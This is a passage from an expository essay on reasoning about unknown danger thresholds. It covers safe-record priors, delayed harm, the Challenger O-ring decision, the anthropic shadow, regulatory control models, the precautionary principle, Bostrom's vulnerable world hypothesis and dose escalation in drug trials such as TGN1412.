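The power law suits someone who does not know even the order of magnitude of the threshold and thinks it could well be low. Once the technology has safely passed the low values, the threshold is probably far off, and a step of 5 is small by comparison. A safe record is then reassuring in the way people usually mean when they cite one.

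The same safe record can therefore raise the estimated risk of the next step, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the prior. The record can help a little in choosing between the priors. The chance of reaching level 50 safely was 50% under the uniform prior, 61% under the exponential and only 2% under the power law, so a safe arrival is strong evidence against the power law. But it barely favours the exponential over the uniform, even though the next step is twice as risky under the uniform.

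The power law also stops being reassuring if the steps grow with the technology. Many technologies grow by a certain percentage each year, so it is natural to measure their steps in doublings. Under the power law, every doubling has a 50% chance of crossing the threshold, whether it goes from 10 to 20 or from 50 to 100. Under the exponential prior, the risk of a doubling rises from about 10% at level 10 to 39% at level 50. Under the uniform prior, a doubling from 50 is certain to cross the threshold.

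A system can reach a new extreme by chance as well as by decision. In most earlier models of unknown tipping points, the system changes only as the manager chooses. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* models a reserve that also fluctuates at random, for example with the weather, so a bad season can push it to a new low and possibly across the threshold.

### Harm that takes time to appear

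The formula works only if harm appears as soon as the technology crosses its danger threshold. Suppose instead that harm takes two years to appear and that use of the technology doubles every year. Use two years ago was a quarter of today's level, so a lack of observed harm today is evidence only that a quarter of today's level was safe.

If today's level is 40, the record covers levels up to 10, and the technology may already have crossed the threshold somewhere between 10 and 40. The chance that it has is 33% under the uniform prior, 26% under the exponential and 75% under the power law. This is the legacy of the past that Liski and Salanié describe. When growth is fast, this risk can be much larger than the risk of any single new step.

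Waiting reduces the legacy only if growth stops. While use doubles each year, the tested level doubles too, so it stays at a quarter of the current level. If use stays at 40, another year without accidents extends the tested range to 20, and a second extends it to 40.

In general, the tested share of the current level is 2 to the power of −(delay ÷ doubling time). If use doubles every year, a five-year delay means that only a thirty-second of today's level has been tested. The share is much larger when growth is slow. If use grows by 10% a year, a two-year delay means that 83% of today's level has been tested. Chlorofluorocarbons took years to cause damage after their release, so the absence of observed damage was poor evidence that the current level was safe.

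This reasoning also assumes that someone would notice the harm once it appeared. Nobody could have noticed the harm from leaded petrol, at least until instruments improved, so a clean record was very weak evidence of its safety.

### The Challenger launch

The engineers and managers who discussed whether to launch Challenger had a record of successful flights, a record of damage on those flights, and a forecast of colder weather than on any of them. On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in the shuttle's right booster rocket. The shuttle broke up as a result, and all seven people on board died. Two rubber rings, called O-rings, were supposed to seal each joint, with the second as a backup for the first.

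The night before the Challenger launch, engineers and managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, held a three-hour teleconference about the cold. The forecast for launch time was 31°F (about −1°C), and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F (12°C). According to *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, 1989; introduction reprinted in Cherry, *Challenger*), a plot of earlier O-ring damage against temperature played an important role in the discussion. It showed only the seven flights with damage in the main booster joints, known as field joints. The coldest flight had the most damage, with three incidents, but the second-worst, with two, was the warmest of the seven, at 75°F. The points made a rough U shape, and the group concluded that the flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

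The plot left out the flights without damage, because the people analysing the data thought that those flights had nothing to add about temperature. In fact they contained most of the information. The boosters from one of the 24 earlier flights had been lost at sea, which left 23 to compare:

| Temperature of the joint | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 |
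| Above 65°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones was one in 253. That figure somewhat overstates the case, because the cutoff between the coldest flights and the rest was chosen after looking at the data. But the National Academies also fitted a curve to all the flights, without a cutoff, and found a temperature effect that was very unlikely to be due to chance.

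Some people at the teleconference argued for waiting until the temperature was above 53°F. Thiokol first recommended this in writing, then reversed its position over its engineers' continuing objections. In its final message to NASA, Thiokol called the temperature data inconclusive but noted that colder O-rings would be harder and would take longer to seal. According to the Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, the people who made the final decision to launch did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation or the recent history of O-ring problems. The air temperature when Challenger took off was 36°F, 15 degrees lower than at any earlier launch, as the Los Angeles Times (1986) reported from the commission's findings.

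#### The estimate for 31°F

Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley asked what a statistician could have worked out that evening from the 23 flights. They used logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve to the probability of damage as the temperature changes. They estimated at least a 13% chance of a catastrophic field-joint failure for a launch at 31°F, and about 2% if the launch had waited until the temperature reached 60°F.

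The 13% estimate is slightly above the 12% upper bound that the rule of three gives for the same period. The two figures are compatible because the rule assumes every flight is equally dangerous, while the regression uses the damage on past flights to estimate the risk on one exceptionally cold day.

The National Academies' calculation for the same launch shows where such an estimate comes from, although the Academies offered it only as an illustration of the method. Its curve for the chance p that the first O-ring in a joint would erode, at temperature t and with the leak-test pressure then in use, was:

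ln[p/(1 − p)] = 8.3 − 0.17t

This makes p about 33% at 53°F and about 95% at 31°F. On past flights, hot gas had blown past the first ring in 7 of the 24 cases of erosion, and in 2 of those 7 it had also eroded the second ring. Multiplying 0.95 by 7/24 and by 2/7 gives a chance of about 7.9% per joint that the gas would erode the second ring at 31°F.

The last number needed was the chance, a, that an eroded second ring would fail. Nobody could estimate it from the flights, because no second ring had ever failed. The shuttle had six field joints, so the chance of at least one failure was:

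1 − (1 − 0.079a)⁶

This comes to about 5% if a is 0.1, 21% if a is 0.5, and 39% if a is 1. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, had written that if the first ring in a field joint failed to seal, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held. Read literally, that means a is near 0.5. The final risk therefore depended heavily on a, and a record with no joint failures was almost no help in estimating it.

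#### Extrapolating below 53°F

Any estimate of the risk at 31°F based on the earlier flights has to extrapolate. Those flights covered a range of 28 degrees, from 53°F to 81°F, and the forecast was 22 degrees colder than the coldest of them. The National Academies' 90% interval for the chance of erosion at 31°F ran from about 50% to almost 100%, and even that interval depends on the S-shaped curve being the right one. Other curves could fit the flights about equally well and give quite different answers at 31°F.

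Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O-Ring Data*, regard this as a basic weakness of logistic regression for such a problem. In their alternative, experts first judge how likely damage is in general and how the evidence might look at untested temperatures. The model then gives a separate probability of damage for each assumed strength of the temperature effect, and decision makers can choose a value, or a lower bound, that fits their engineering knowledge. This method still involves guesswork but makes it visible. The 13% figure is best understood as the result of one reasonable curve.

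Bench tests gave better evidence about the cold than launches did. In early 1985 Thiokol tested how well an O-ring could stay in contact with a metal surface moving away from it. At 100°F the ring stayed in contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds. At 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test. That last test was already colder than any flight had been, and its result suggested how both rings might fail on the same cold day. Such tests can extend knowledge beyond the flight record without putting a crew at risk.

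#### Counting near misses as successes

NASA and Thiokol also counted damage as part of a good record. The January 1985 flight, at 53°F, left black soot behind the first ring in a field joint, the first time hot gas had got past that ring in such a joint. Thiokol told NASA that low temperature made this more likely, that it could happen again on the next flight, and that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable".

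On another flight that April, the first sealing ring in a booster's nozzle joint eroded by 0.171 inches. Engineers had calculated a maximum of 0.090 inches using a model that assumed the ring would seal, but this one never did. NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, then imposed a formal launch constraint, but waived it for every later flight, including Challenger's last. He told the Rogers Commission that the reviews were meant to check that the damage stayed within the range of earlier experience.

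The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, objected to this reasoning in an appendix to its report. He argued that the designers had not expected erosion, so its appearance was a warning that they did not understand the joint. He compared the earlier successes to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next. The comparison is quite exact for a fixed threshold. If the player does not spin the cylinder again between shots, the risk rises from one in six on the first shot to one in five on the second and one in four on the third, as it does under the uniform prior.

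Near misses are more informative than a simple count of accidents. The shuttle's 24 flights without a disaster put only a loose bound on the risk, but the damage to joints on seven of those flights showed which part was failing, in what conditions, and how close it had come to causing a disaster.

### The anthropic shadow

Some catastrophes would leave nobody behind to examine the record. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue that this makes history a biased guide to the worst natural risks, such as supervolcanoes and asteroid impacts. Anyone who looks back will find a past that their ancestors survived, however dangerous it was. Ćirković and colleagues use "anthropic shadow" to mean the part of history that nobody could observe for this reason.

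Their basic model has one possible eruption. It happens with probability P, and if it happens, humanity survives with probability Q. Given that people are here to ask, the probability that the eruption happened is:

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to one in 11, or about 9%. The real chance of an eruption is 5.5 times the chance that survivors should expect to find one in their past. This ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that we should have no confidence in risk estimates based on past frequencies when the event would certainly kill everyone.

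Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the calculation but argues that Ćirković and colleagues draw the wrong inference from it. If people somehow knew that P was 50%, they should expect to find eruptions in only about one in 11 past periods. But finding that record does not justify concluding that P is 50%, because the people who find it have also survived, and their survival is strong evidence that eruptions are rare.

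A small example shows how the two effects combine. Suppose people look back over 11 periods and find one eruption, which their ancestors survived. Compare the hypothesis that the chance of an eruption is one in 11 per period with the hypothesis that it is one in two, with Q at 10% in both cases:

- The chance of surviving all 11 periods is 39% at the lower rate and 0.14% at the higher one. Survival alone therefore favours the lower rate by a factor of about 280.
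- Among histories that people survive, exactly one eruption occurs 10% of the time at the lower rate and 39% of the time at the higher one. This favours the higher rate by a factor of about 3.9, and it is the effect that Ćirković and colleagues emphasise.
- Dividing 280 by 3.9 gives about 72, so the evidence as a whole strongly favours the lower rate.

Counting eruptions and ignoring survival gives the same factor of 72. Given that one eruption occurred, the chance of surviving it was 10% under either hypothesis, so survival is not evidence for one over the other. Thomas compares this to a man who tosses a coin to find out whether it is biased, while his dog sometimes barks at heads. Once the man has counted the heads, the dog's silence gives him no further evidence about the coin.

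Ordinary survivorship bias is different, because it comes from the way someone picks a sample. If a researcher seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet, learning that none of them has had a fatal heart attack tells her nothing about the diet. If she had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had lived to 100, that would be impressive evidence. Thomas thinks humanity's survival is unlike the first case, since nobody searched many planets for one with survivors. He also imagines a Martian who has watched the Earth from safety and would have lived to see an eruption that killed everyone on it. She and the people on Earth know the same facts about its history, so Thomas sees no reason for their estimates to differ.

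The dispute depends partly on how people should reason about their own existence. If they take it as given before considering other evidence, survival cannot count in favour of a low rate, and the anthropic shadow returns. Some theories also hold that learning who one is can be evidence about how many people there are, which would affect the odds of any event that changes the size of the population. Thomas admits that his position here is open to dispute, but replies that ordinary reasoning about chances, even about a coin toss, should not have to wait until philosophers settle such questions. That seems right for the supervolcano, because the alternative is to ignore the most informative fact available.

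The practical difference can be very large. Thomas discusses a study by Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) of the risk that natural causes will drive humanity extinct. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years. Without a correction for the shadow, this record supports an extinction risk of one in 100 million per year about a million times more strongly than a risk of one in 14,000. If observers could only have appeared after 200,000 years, the study's correction would make the record worthless as evidence, but on Thomas's account it would still support the lower risk just as strongly.

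Even if Thomas is right, a safe record is evidence only about risks that have stayed roughly constant. A long history without natural extinction is not evidence about a technology that has just reached a new level. But sometimes natural events have already reached that level. In the 1980s the physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees argued that particle accelerators would not trigger a collapse of the vacuum, because cosmic rays had long been producing more energetic collisions without causing one. Ćirković and colleagues call this argument partly misleading, since nobody would be left to observe such a collapse. On Thomas's view, the Earth's survival is legitimate evidence, and it covers energies beyond those the accelerators would reach.

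## Choosing a level of control when the threshold is unknown

A regulator who has learned all they can from a technology's record still has to decide how much of the technology to permit. The usual starting point is to weigh the benefit of permitting more against the chance that doing so crosses the dangerous threshold.

### Benefits against the chance of crossing

Let x be the highest level that the rules permit, so a lower x means stricter control. B(x) is the benefit of using the technology up to that level, L is the loss if it crosses the threshold, and F(x) is the probability that the threshold lies at or below x. The expected payoff is:

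B(x) − L × F(x)

The best x maximizes this quantity. At that level, the benefit of one more small step usually equals the expected loss the step adds.

Suppose that B(x) is 20√x. The first 25 units then bring a benefit of 100 and the next 25 add only 41, as happens when people put a technology to its best uses first. Suppose also that L is 200 and that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, so the expected payoff is 20√x − 2x:

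| Permitted level | Benefit | Chance of crossing | Expected loss | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | 50 | 6.25% | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 25 | 100 | 25% | 50 | 50 |
| 50 | 141 | 50% | 100 | 41 |
| 100 | 200 | 100% | 200 | 0 |

The best level is 25, which carries a one-in-four chance of disaster. The risk is that high because the disaster is fairly mild, with a loss no greater than the technology's value at full use. If L doubles to 400, the best level falls to 6.25. In this example the best level is inversely proportional to the square of the loss, so ten times the original loss would cut it from 25 to 0.25.

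People may disagree about L as much as they do about the threshold, and in this example underestimating L reduces the expected payoff by twice as much as overestimating it. A regulator who believes that L is 200 when it is really 400 will permit a level of 25 and get an expected payoff of 0, when 25 was available. A regulator who believes that L is 400 when it is really 200 will permit a level of 6.25 and get 37.5, when 50 was available.

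Now suppose we learn from research that no level below 40 is dangerous, so the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 100. The best level rises to 40, which means the control can be loosened. Going one unit higher would add about 1.6 of benefit but 3.3 of expected loss. Moving to 40 raises the expected payoff from 50 to about 126 and cuts the chance of disaster from 25% to zero.

The formula assumes that society keeps the whole benefit even if the technology crosses the threshold. That was roughly true of leaded petrol, since cars went on running while the lead harmed children. If a crossing instead halts the technology at the threshold, society keeps the benefits up to that point but gets no more, and the best level in the original example falls from 25 to about 17. If a crossing also destroys those benefits, as the collapse of a civilisation would, the best level is about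 11.

### Models of unknown tipping points

Regulators can usually raise the permitted level gradually and watch what happens. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s, mostly for natural resources and the climate. If harm appears as soon as the technology crosses the threshold, another small step is worthwhile if its benefit exceeds the hazard rate multiplied by the damage.

In the example where crossing the threshold halts the technology, a society that starts from zero should, under this rule, climb to about 17 and stop. But a society that has already reached 40 without harm should stay there. Going higher isn't worth the risk, and going back would give up benefits without making anyone safer, because every level up to 40 has proved safe. Liski and Salanié trace this result to Tsur and Zemel (1994), who found a range of levels at which the best policy is to stay put.

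Two societies with the same values and original beliefs can therefore both be right to settle at different levels, because one went further before it started to think about the danger. Unfortunately, the rule also rewards recklessness that happened to turn out well, since a company that advances quickly before anyone sets a limit can correctly argue that its present level has proved safe.

*Watch Your Step* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2014) adds an unknown threshold to a numerical model of the climate and the economy. In each period, the model's policymaker observes whether the climate has tipped and updates its estimate of where the threshold lies. The possibility of tipping raises the optimal carbon tax, and the increase grows over time. It also lowers peak warming under the optimal policy by up to 0.5°C, as much as the gap between the Paris Agreement's two temperature goals. The growing effect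 on the tax makes sense if the threshold must lie below some upper limit, as it does under the uniform prior.

#### When harm arrives late

These results rely on immediate feedback. Liski and Salanié drop that assumption, so a catastrophe may already be on its way when the planner chooses. When their planner raises the level steadily and then stops for good, the stopping point satisfies:

marginal benefit = d × [(1 − π) × h × D + π × D′]

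Here π is the legacy of the past, h is the hazard rate and D is the damage from a catastrophe. D′ is the extra damage per unit increase in society's level at the time the catastrophe arrives. The term with h × D is the risk of starting a catastrophe, and the term with D′ is the harm from worsening one that has already begun. If π is zero, the planner worries only about starting a catastrophe, while if π is one, harm is certain and only its size can still change.

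The remaining factor, d, is a discount for the delay. If the catastrophe arrives 20 years after the crossing on average, and the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, d is about 0.63. Without a delay, d is 1. A delay makes the planner bolder because distant harm counts for less.

The belief that a catastrophe may already be under way can greatly change how strict the controls should be. In one simulated pandemic, a planner who cares a lot about economic activity would let infections rise to 300 (in arbitrary units) if no catastrophe were possible. The planner stops at 50 if certain that no hospital collapse is under way, but at 110 if certain that one is. A planner who cares more about lives keeps the lockdown longer the more strongly they suspect a collapse is under way, though infections eventually return to their starting level if no collapse comes.

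So the same preferences can justify either a lockdown or letting infections rise, depending on how infections reached their current level. Liski and Salanié suggest that this helps explain why Sweden's Covid-19 policies were more lenient than those of Finland and Norway, even though the three countries have similar hospitals and values. This explanation may be right, but it is hard to test because the model can justify both responses.

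Their most extreme result concerns a carbon budget of unknown size. Each unit of emissions brings the same benefit and adds the same amount to the eventual damage. If the benefit is larger than the discounted damage that restraint would avoid, and the legacy is above a critical value, the best policy is to emit at the maximum rate for ever, which makes the catastrophe certain.

The logic is sound, but like any argument for fatalism, it fails if restraint would still limit the damage substantially. The result also depends on damage growing linearly. If each further unit did more harm than the last, restraint would eventually be worthwhile. Anyone who profits from the technology also has a motive to claim that it is already too late for restraint.

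Liski and Salanié also assume that the hazard rate never falls as the level rises, and the simple rule is reliable only if that holds. The assumption excludes the power-law prior, under which safe progress makes the next step less risky. If the hazard rate at level x is 1/x and the other numbers stay as before, one more unit from level 200 adds 0.71 of benefit and 1 of expected loss, while from level 500 it adds 0.45 of benefit and only 0.40 of expected loss. A regulator who judges one small step at a time would refuse to move from 200, even though a long advance could be worthwhile overall.

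### Keeping options open

A regulator who expects to know more later has a further reason for restraint. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible development, such as building on a wilderness. If people preserve the wilderness, they can still develop it once they know more about how much they value it, but if they develop it first, they can't restore it. This gives preservation an extra value, called quasi-option value, which even a decision-maker who doesn't dislike risk should count.

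According to OECD guidance, quasi-option value exists only when people are uncertain, the action is irreversible, and there is an opportunity to learn more.

The earlier example can show how much this is worth. Suppose that a laboratory test, due next year, will reveal whether the threshold lies below 40:

- There is a 40% chance of bad news. The threshold would then be somewhere from 0 to 40, the best level would be 4, and the expected payoff would be 20.
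- There is a 60% chance of good news. The best level would then be 40, with a payoff of about 126.

A regulator who waits for the result gains about 84 on average, compared with 50 for one who chooses now. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the loss from a year's delay is less than about 34.

The regulator doesn't have to ban the technology while waiting for the test. The sensible provisional level is 4, which will be acceptable whatever the test shows, so permitting it now doesn't rule out any later choice. If no test were coming, the best level would be 25, but allowing 25 now would give up the chance to respond to a bad result.

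#### When learning argues for less control

The test helps because it gives a result whether or not anyone uses the technology. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and points out that Arrow and Fisher's argument assumed it. He was discussing an article by the economist Myrick Freeman, who had considered cases where development itself produces information.

If only use of the technology can show where the danger lies, a regulator who stays at level 4 can still permit more later but never learns whether to do so. The expected payoff is then 32, compared with 50 at level 25. The chance to learn is then a reason to permit somewhat more now, because what the trial reveals will improve every later decision. This argument works best when a trial can fail without causing most of the harm the controls are meant to prevent.

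Control can be irreversible too. The OECD points to dedicated investment, meaning spending on equipment that has only one use, and gives fishing fleets as a common example. If a rule forces an industry to rebuild its factories and the danger later turns out to be imaginary, nobody can recover the money. Postponing the rule therefore has some option value. This matters most for controls that require heavy construction, and much less for a temporary limit on sales, which a regulator can easily lift.

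*A class of singular control problems with tipping points* contains an extreme case of learning by use. A manager draws on a reserve that tips if it falls to an unknown low level, after which the manager can still use it, but on worse terms. In one version, the manager would like to withdraw a large amount at once if that didn't tip the reserve. But such a withdrawal might take the reserve far past the tipping point, even though the manager would have wanted to stop at that point and let the reserve recover.

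The solution is to find the tipping point as fast as possible by withdrawing quickly but continuously and stopping as soon as the reserve tips. A faster withdrawal is always slightly better, so strictly speaking no best policy exists.

The advice to explore quickly would be disastrous in many of the cases that worry regulators, because it assumes that crossing the threshold is survivable and that the manager sees it immediately. The effects of chlorofluorocarbons took years to appear, so rapid growth only built up damage that nobody could yet see. How quickly a regulator should explore therefore depends largely on how soon they could tell that the threshold had been crossed.

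### When nobody can supply the probabilities

All these calculations require F, the probability that the threshold lies below a given level. Sometimes experts can offer only a range of possible distributions. In the example, suppose some experts think the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, others think the range is 0 to 50, and the regulator cannot judge between them. A cautious regulator might choose the level with the best expected payoff under the less favourable distribution. That level is 6.25, the same as if the loss had doubled.

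Economists use "Knightian uncertainty", or "ambiguity", to mean uncertainty that people cannot confidently express as probabilities. In *Ambiguous tipping points*, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) gave the policymaker in their climate model a dislike of ambiguity. This dislike can affect policy in two ways, because policy changes the chance of tipping and because the same policy has different effects before and after tipping. In their simulations it raised the optimal carbon tax only slightly, which suggests that a sensible climate policy need not wait for experts to agree on the odds. But their policymaker still starts with candidate probabilities, and for a new technology there may be none worth using.

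Maximin, a rule that needs no probabilities, chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. In the example, the worst outcome of permitting any level up to 100 is a loss of 200 against a benefit of at most 200, for a net value of zero or less. Permitting nothing yields zero. Maximin therefore never favours permitting the technology, no matter how valuable its safe uses might be.

Another rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the difference between what people got and the best they could have got if they had known the threshold. In the example the largest regret is 200 at every level, so the rule gives no guidance on which level to choose. A regulator who permits nothing may discover that almost 100 would have been safe, and that they gave up a benefit of 200. A regulator who permits 25 may discover that the threshold was exactly 25, and that stopping just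 short of it would have avoided a loss of 200.

#### The precautionary principle

The precautionary principle is the best-known attempt to guide policy when a danger threshold is unknown. Governments adopted a mild version in the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. That rule would have mattered for leaded petrol in 1926. But the declaration does not specify how strict the measures should be.

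Stronger versions of the precautionary principle call for precautions whenever an activity threatens harm, even if nobody has established cause and effect. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a principle, taken literally, would forbid everything, including bans and inaction, because nearly every option carries some risk. A ban on nuclear power may mean more deaths from coal smoke, and patients may die during a long delay in approving a drug they need. Sunstein thinks the principle appears to give guidance only because people tend to notice vivid or new dangers and overlook those they have lived with for years.

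The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tries to rescue the principle by narrowing it. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), he defends maximin, but only under conditions that he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls:

- decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities
- they care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees
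- the other options have outcomes that they could not accept.

Gardiner adds that the dangers must be realistic, so a far-fetched story about a drug that might end the world does not count. His version avoids Sunstein's objection because it does not apply in most cases. It would forbid the technology in the numerical example only if people cared little about the benefits, whereas plain maximin would forbid it even if they cared a great deal.

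Leaded petrol fits most of Gardiner's conditions. No one could put a probability on mass poisoning, the outcome was unacceptable, and the deaths at the refineries made it realistic. The condition about gains is harder to apply. Car makers thought the additive very valuable, while someone who expected engineers to find a substitute would have thought losing it bearable. Gardiner's principle identifies what the two sides would need to argue about, but it doesn't provide a way to settle the disagreement.

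Daniel Steel, another philosopher, describes precautionary rules in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) as combinations of a possible harm, a standard of evidence and a recommended precaution. One such rule is that people should severely restrict an activity if there is a scientifically plausible way for it to cause a catastrophe. Steel also requires the precaution to be proportionate, which involves two tests. Under the consistency test, the rule must not recommend a precaution that it would also forbid. Under the efficiency test, if several precautions pass, people should prefer the one with the fewest bad side effects.

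The consistency test is a direct reply to Sunstein. In 1925, a rule restricting any product with a plausible route to mass poisoning would have stopped sales of leaded petrol. The rule would not also have forbidden the ban, because nobody had described a plausible way for the ban to poison anyone. For nuclear power, a rule against any activity that might kill thousands would forbid reactors, but it would also forbid a ban on reactors if coal replaced them. This rule fails the test, so the regulator has to look for a narrower one, perhaps requiring better containment.

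Gardiner and Steel answer the charge that the principle must forbid every option. But a regulator who applies either version still has to judge how plausible a danger is, how much the benefits matter and how bad the alternatives are. These judgments are rough estimates of the terms in B(x) − L × F(x). The principle is most useful when the worst outcome on one side is far worse than anything on the other, because rough estimates are then good enough. Sunstein accepts something like maximin for certain catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can assign, so the two camps disagree less about those cases than the argument suggests.

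Someone might also want a precautionary rule because they do not trust later decisions. Martimort and Guillouet, in *Precaution, Information and Time Inconsistency on the Value of the Precautionary Principle*, define the principle as a cap on actions that nobody can adjust for a fixed period, and examine when such a cap is worth having. Liski and Salanié describe a later version of this work, in which successive decision-makers may not know what their predecessors did and so cannot work out the legacy of past actions. With a binding cap, they at least know how high the level could have gone. The drawback is that nobody can adjust the cap during that period, even if new evidence shows it is too strict or too loose.

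### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Most precautionary rules apply to a particular activity that already looks dangerous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers whether the world may need strong controls before anyone has identified the danger.

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball is a technology that by default devastates the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has so far avoided drawing one mainly by luck. Nobody examines each ball before drawing it, and nobody can put one back, because people can't un-invent a technology.

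Bostrom's main example is nuclear weapons. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which only large organisations can produce, but physicists did not know in advance that making one would be so difficult. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could release the same energy with a few common materials on a kitchen table. Even if very few people wanted to destroy a city, somebody would do it, and others would follow. In that world, civilisation would cross the danger threshold when knowledge of the method spread.

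Other black balls would not need a malicious user. A technology might give powerful states a strong incentive to strike first, or give millions of people a small incentive to do something ruinous when everyone does it. It might also contain a hidden danger that its developers discover by accident. Bostrom mentions the Castle Bravo nuclear test as a real case of experts misjudging what they were about to set off.

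Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology continues to develop, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns, no institution can reliably solve the most serious problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would use a destructive technology. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in the world's economic output that lasts over a decade.

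If the hypothesis is true, waiting for evidence about each technology could be fatal. After someone discovered an easy way to destroy cities, there would be little time to build a police force that could stop its use, or an international body that could make every country cooperate. The controls would have to exist already, or be ready to switch on. Bostrom thinks stopping technological development altogether is unrealistic, but he favours slowing the most dangerous fields and speeding up protective ones. For general protection, he looks to extremely effective policing and strong global governance. His example of such policing is a device that everyone would have to wear. It would send pictures and sound to computers, which would alert human officers to suspicious behaviour.

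Bostrom argues that the hypothesis gives a reason in favour of these controls, which other reasons might outweigh. He does not claim to have proved the hypothesis or conclude that the world should introduce such a system. The history of invention can't settle whether the hypothesis is true, because a long run of white and grey balls is weak evidence about the next one, particularly if recent inventions come from a part of the urn that nobody had reached before. But the urn metaphor treats each invention on its own, while in practice new technology also produces new defences, such as vaccines against new diseases.

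The most serious objection is that the controls could themselves cause a catastrophe. A government that could watch everyone and faced no rival could suppress any opposition, perhaps permanently. The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a lasting world dictatorship should count among the great risks to humanity. Past totalitarian states competed with freer countries, whose example weakened them from within, but a world state would have no such competitors. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of tyranny but replies that strong controls could also reduce other risks, such as war between great powers.

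Suppose universal surveillance reduced the chance of devastation over a century by 5 percentage points but increased the chance of permanent tyranny by 3. Even ignoring the ordinary harms of living under surveillance, it would be worthwhile only if the tyranny were less than five-thirds as bad as the devastation. Nobody has credible figures for either probability. Steel's consistency test leads to a similar conclusion without figures. A rule that restricts anything that could plausibly lead to catastrophe would support controls on unknown technologies, but it would also rule out universal surveillance, which could lead to permanent tyranny, so the rule cannot justify surveillance as a precaution.

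Narrower controls can pass the test. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies could make synthetic DNA to order, so that fewer people would own machines capable of producing a dangerous virus. Such controls threaten liberty much less than universal surveillance does. But they don't protect against dangers that nobody has imagined yet, and much of the case for standing controls rests on those dangers.

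## Limiting the speed of a technology while learning about it

A regulator who doesn't know how far a technology can safely advance can still limit how fast it advances. The purpose is to learn about the danger while there is still time to act, so a speed limit is only useful if information arrives while it is in force.

People can learn about a technology's dangers by expanding its use and seeing what happens. This approach, called learning by doing, is risky if nobody can undo the expansion. They can also learn by waiting, which means holding the technology at its current scale while scientists run tests, build better instruments or watch for slow effects. In the meantime, they forgo any benefits a larger scale would have brought.

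A speed limit makes most sense when a technology's harm appears only after it has been in use at some scale for some time, because people then need both use and time to learn about the harm. If harm showed itself at once and people could learn about it only by using the technology, they would have good reason to take small steps but no reason to pause between them. Nor would they need to expand use at all before the results came in if waiting were enough to learn about the harm.

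How fast use can safely grow depends on how long harm takes to appear. Suppose a regulator wants past experience to cover at least 80% of the current level of use. If harm takes five years to appear, use can grow by no more than about 4.6% a year. If it takes a month, use can grow by up to 25% a month.

### Dose escalation in drug trials

The first human trials of a new drug have long limited how quickly doses can rise. Researchers find the highest dose that does no visible harm to animals, convert it to a human dose, and divide by a safety factor, usually at least ten. A small group of volunteers takes this starting dose, and doctors monitor them and review the results before giving the next group a higher dose. Early increases are often a doubling or more, and later ones are usually smaller. The doctors stop raising the dose when side effects reach a limit they set before the trial.

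At each step, the number of volunteers who stay well is only weak evidence that the dose is safe. If six people take a dose without a serious reaction, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such reactions is still 39%. Doctors therefore also rely on blood tests and other measurements, which may reveal mild effects before severe ones occur. These measurements help only if the starting dose is below the dangerous threshold and the harm builds up gradually enough to give a warning.

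#### The TGN1412 trial

Neither condition held in a London trial on 13 March 2006. Six healthy men received TGN1412, an antibody that strongly activates T cells, a type of white blood cell. It was intended to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases. All six men became critically ill with multiple organ failure. They survived, but *Living in LALA land?*, a review of antibody design, reports that some had permanent injuries.

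Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that the first dose of the drug was 500 times smaller than one that had been safe in animals. (Another review, *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development*, describes it as the highest dose that had caused no observed harm, which is inconsistent with a 500-fold margin.) The margin failed because the animals were a poor guide to humans. Researchers later suggested that monkeys had not reacted because their T cells carry CD28, the molecule that TGN1412 targets, differently from human ones. Dividing the safe dose for an insensitive animal by 500 does not necessarily give a safe dose for a human. Later calculations suggested that the first dose was enough to occupy about 90% of the volunteers' CD28 molecules, so the trial had in effect started near the top of the dose range.

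The doctors also left too little time between volunteers. They began the infusions about ten minutes apart, but the first symptoms took around an hour to appear, and by then it was too late to protect most of the other men. If the doctors had treated one man and waited until the next day, they would probably have harmed only him.

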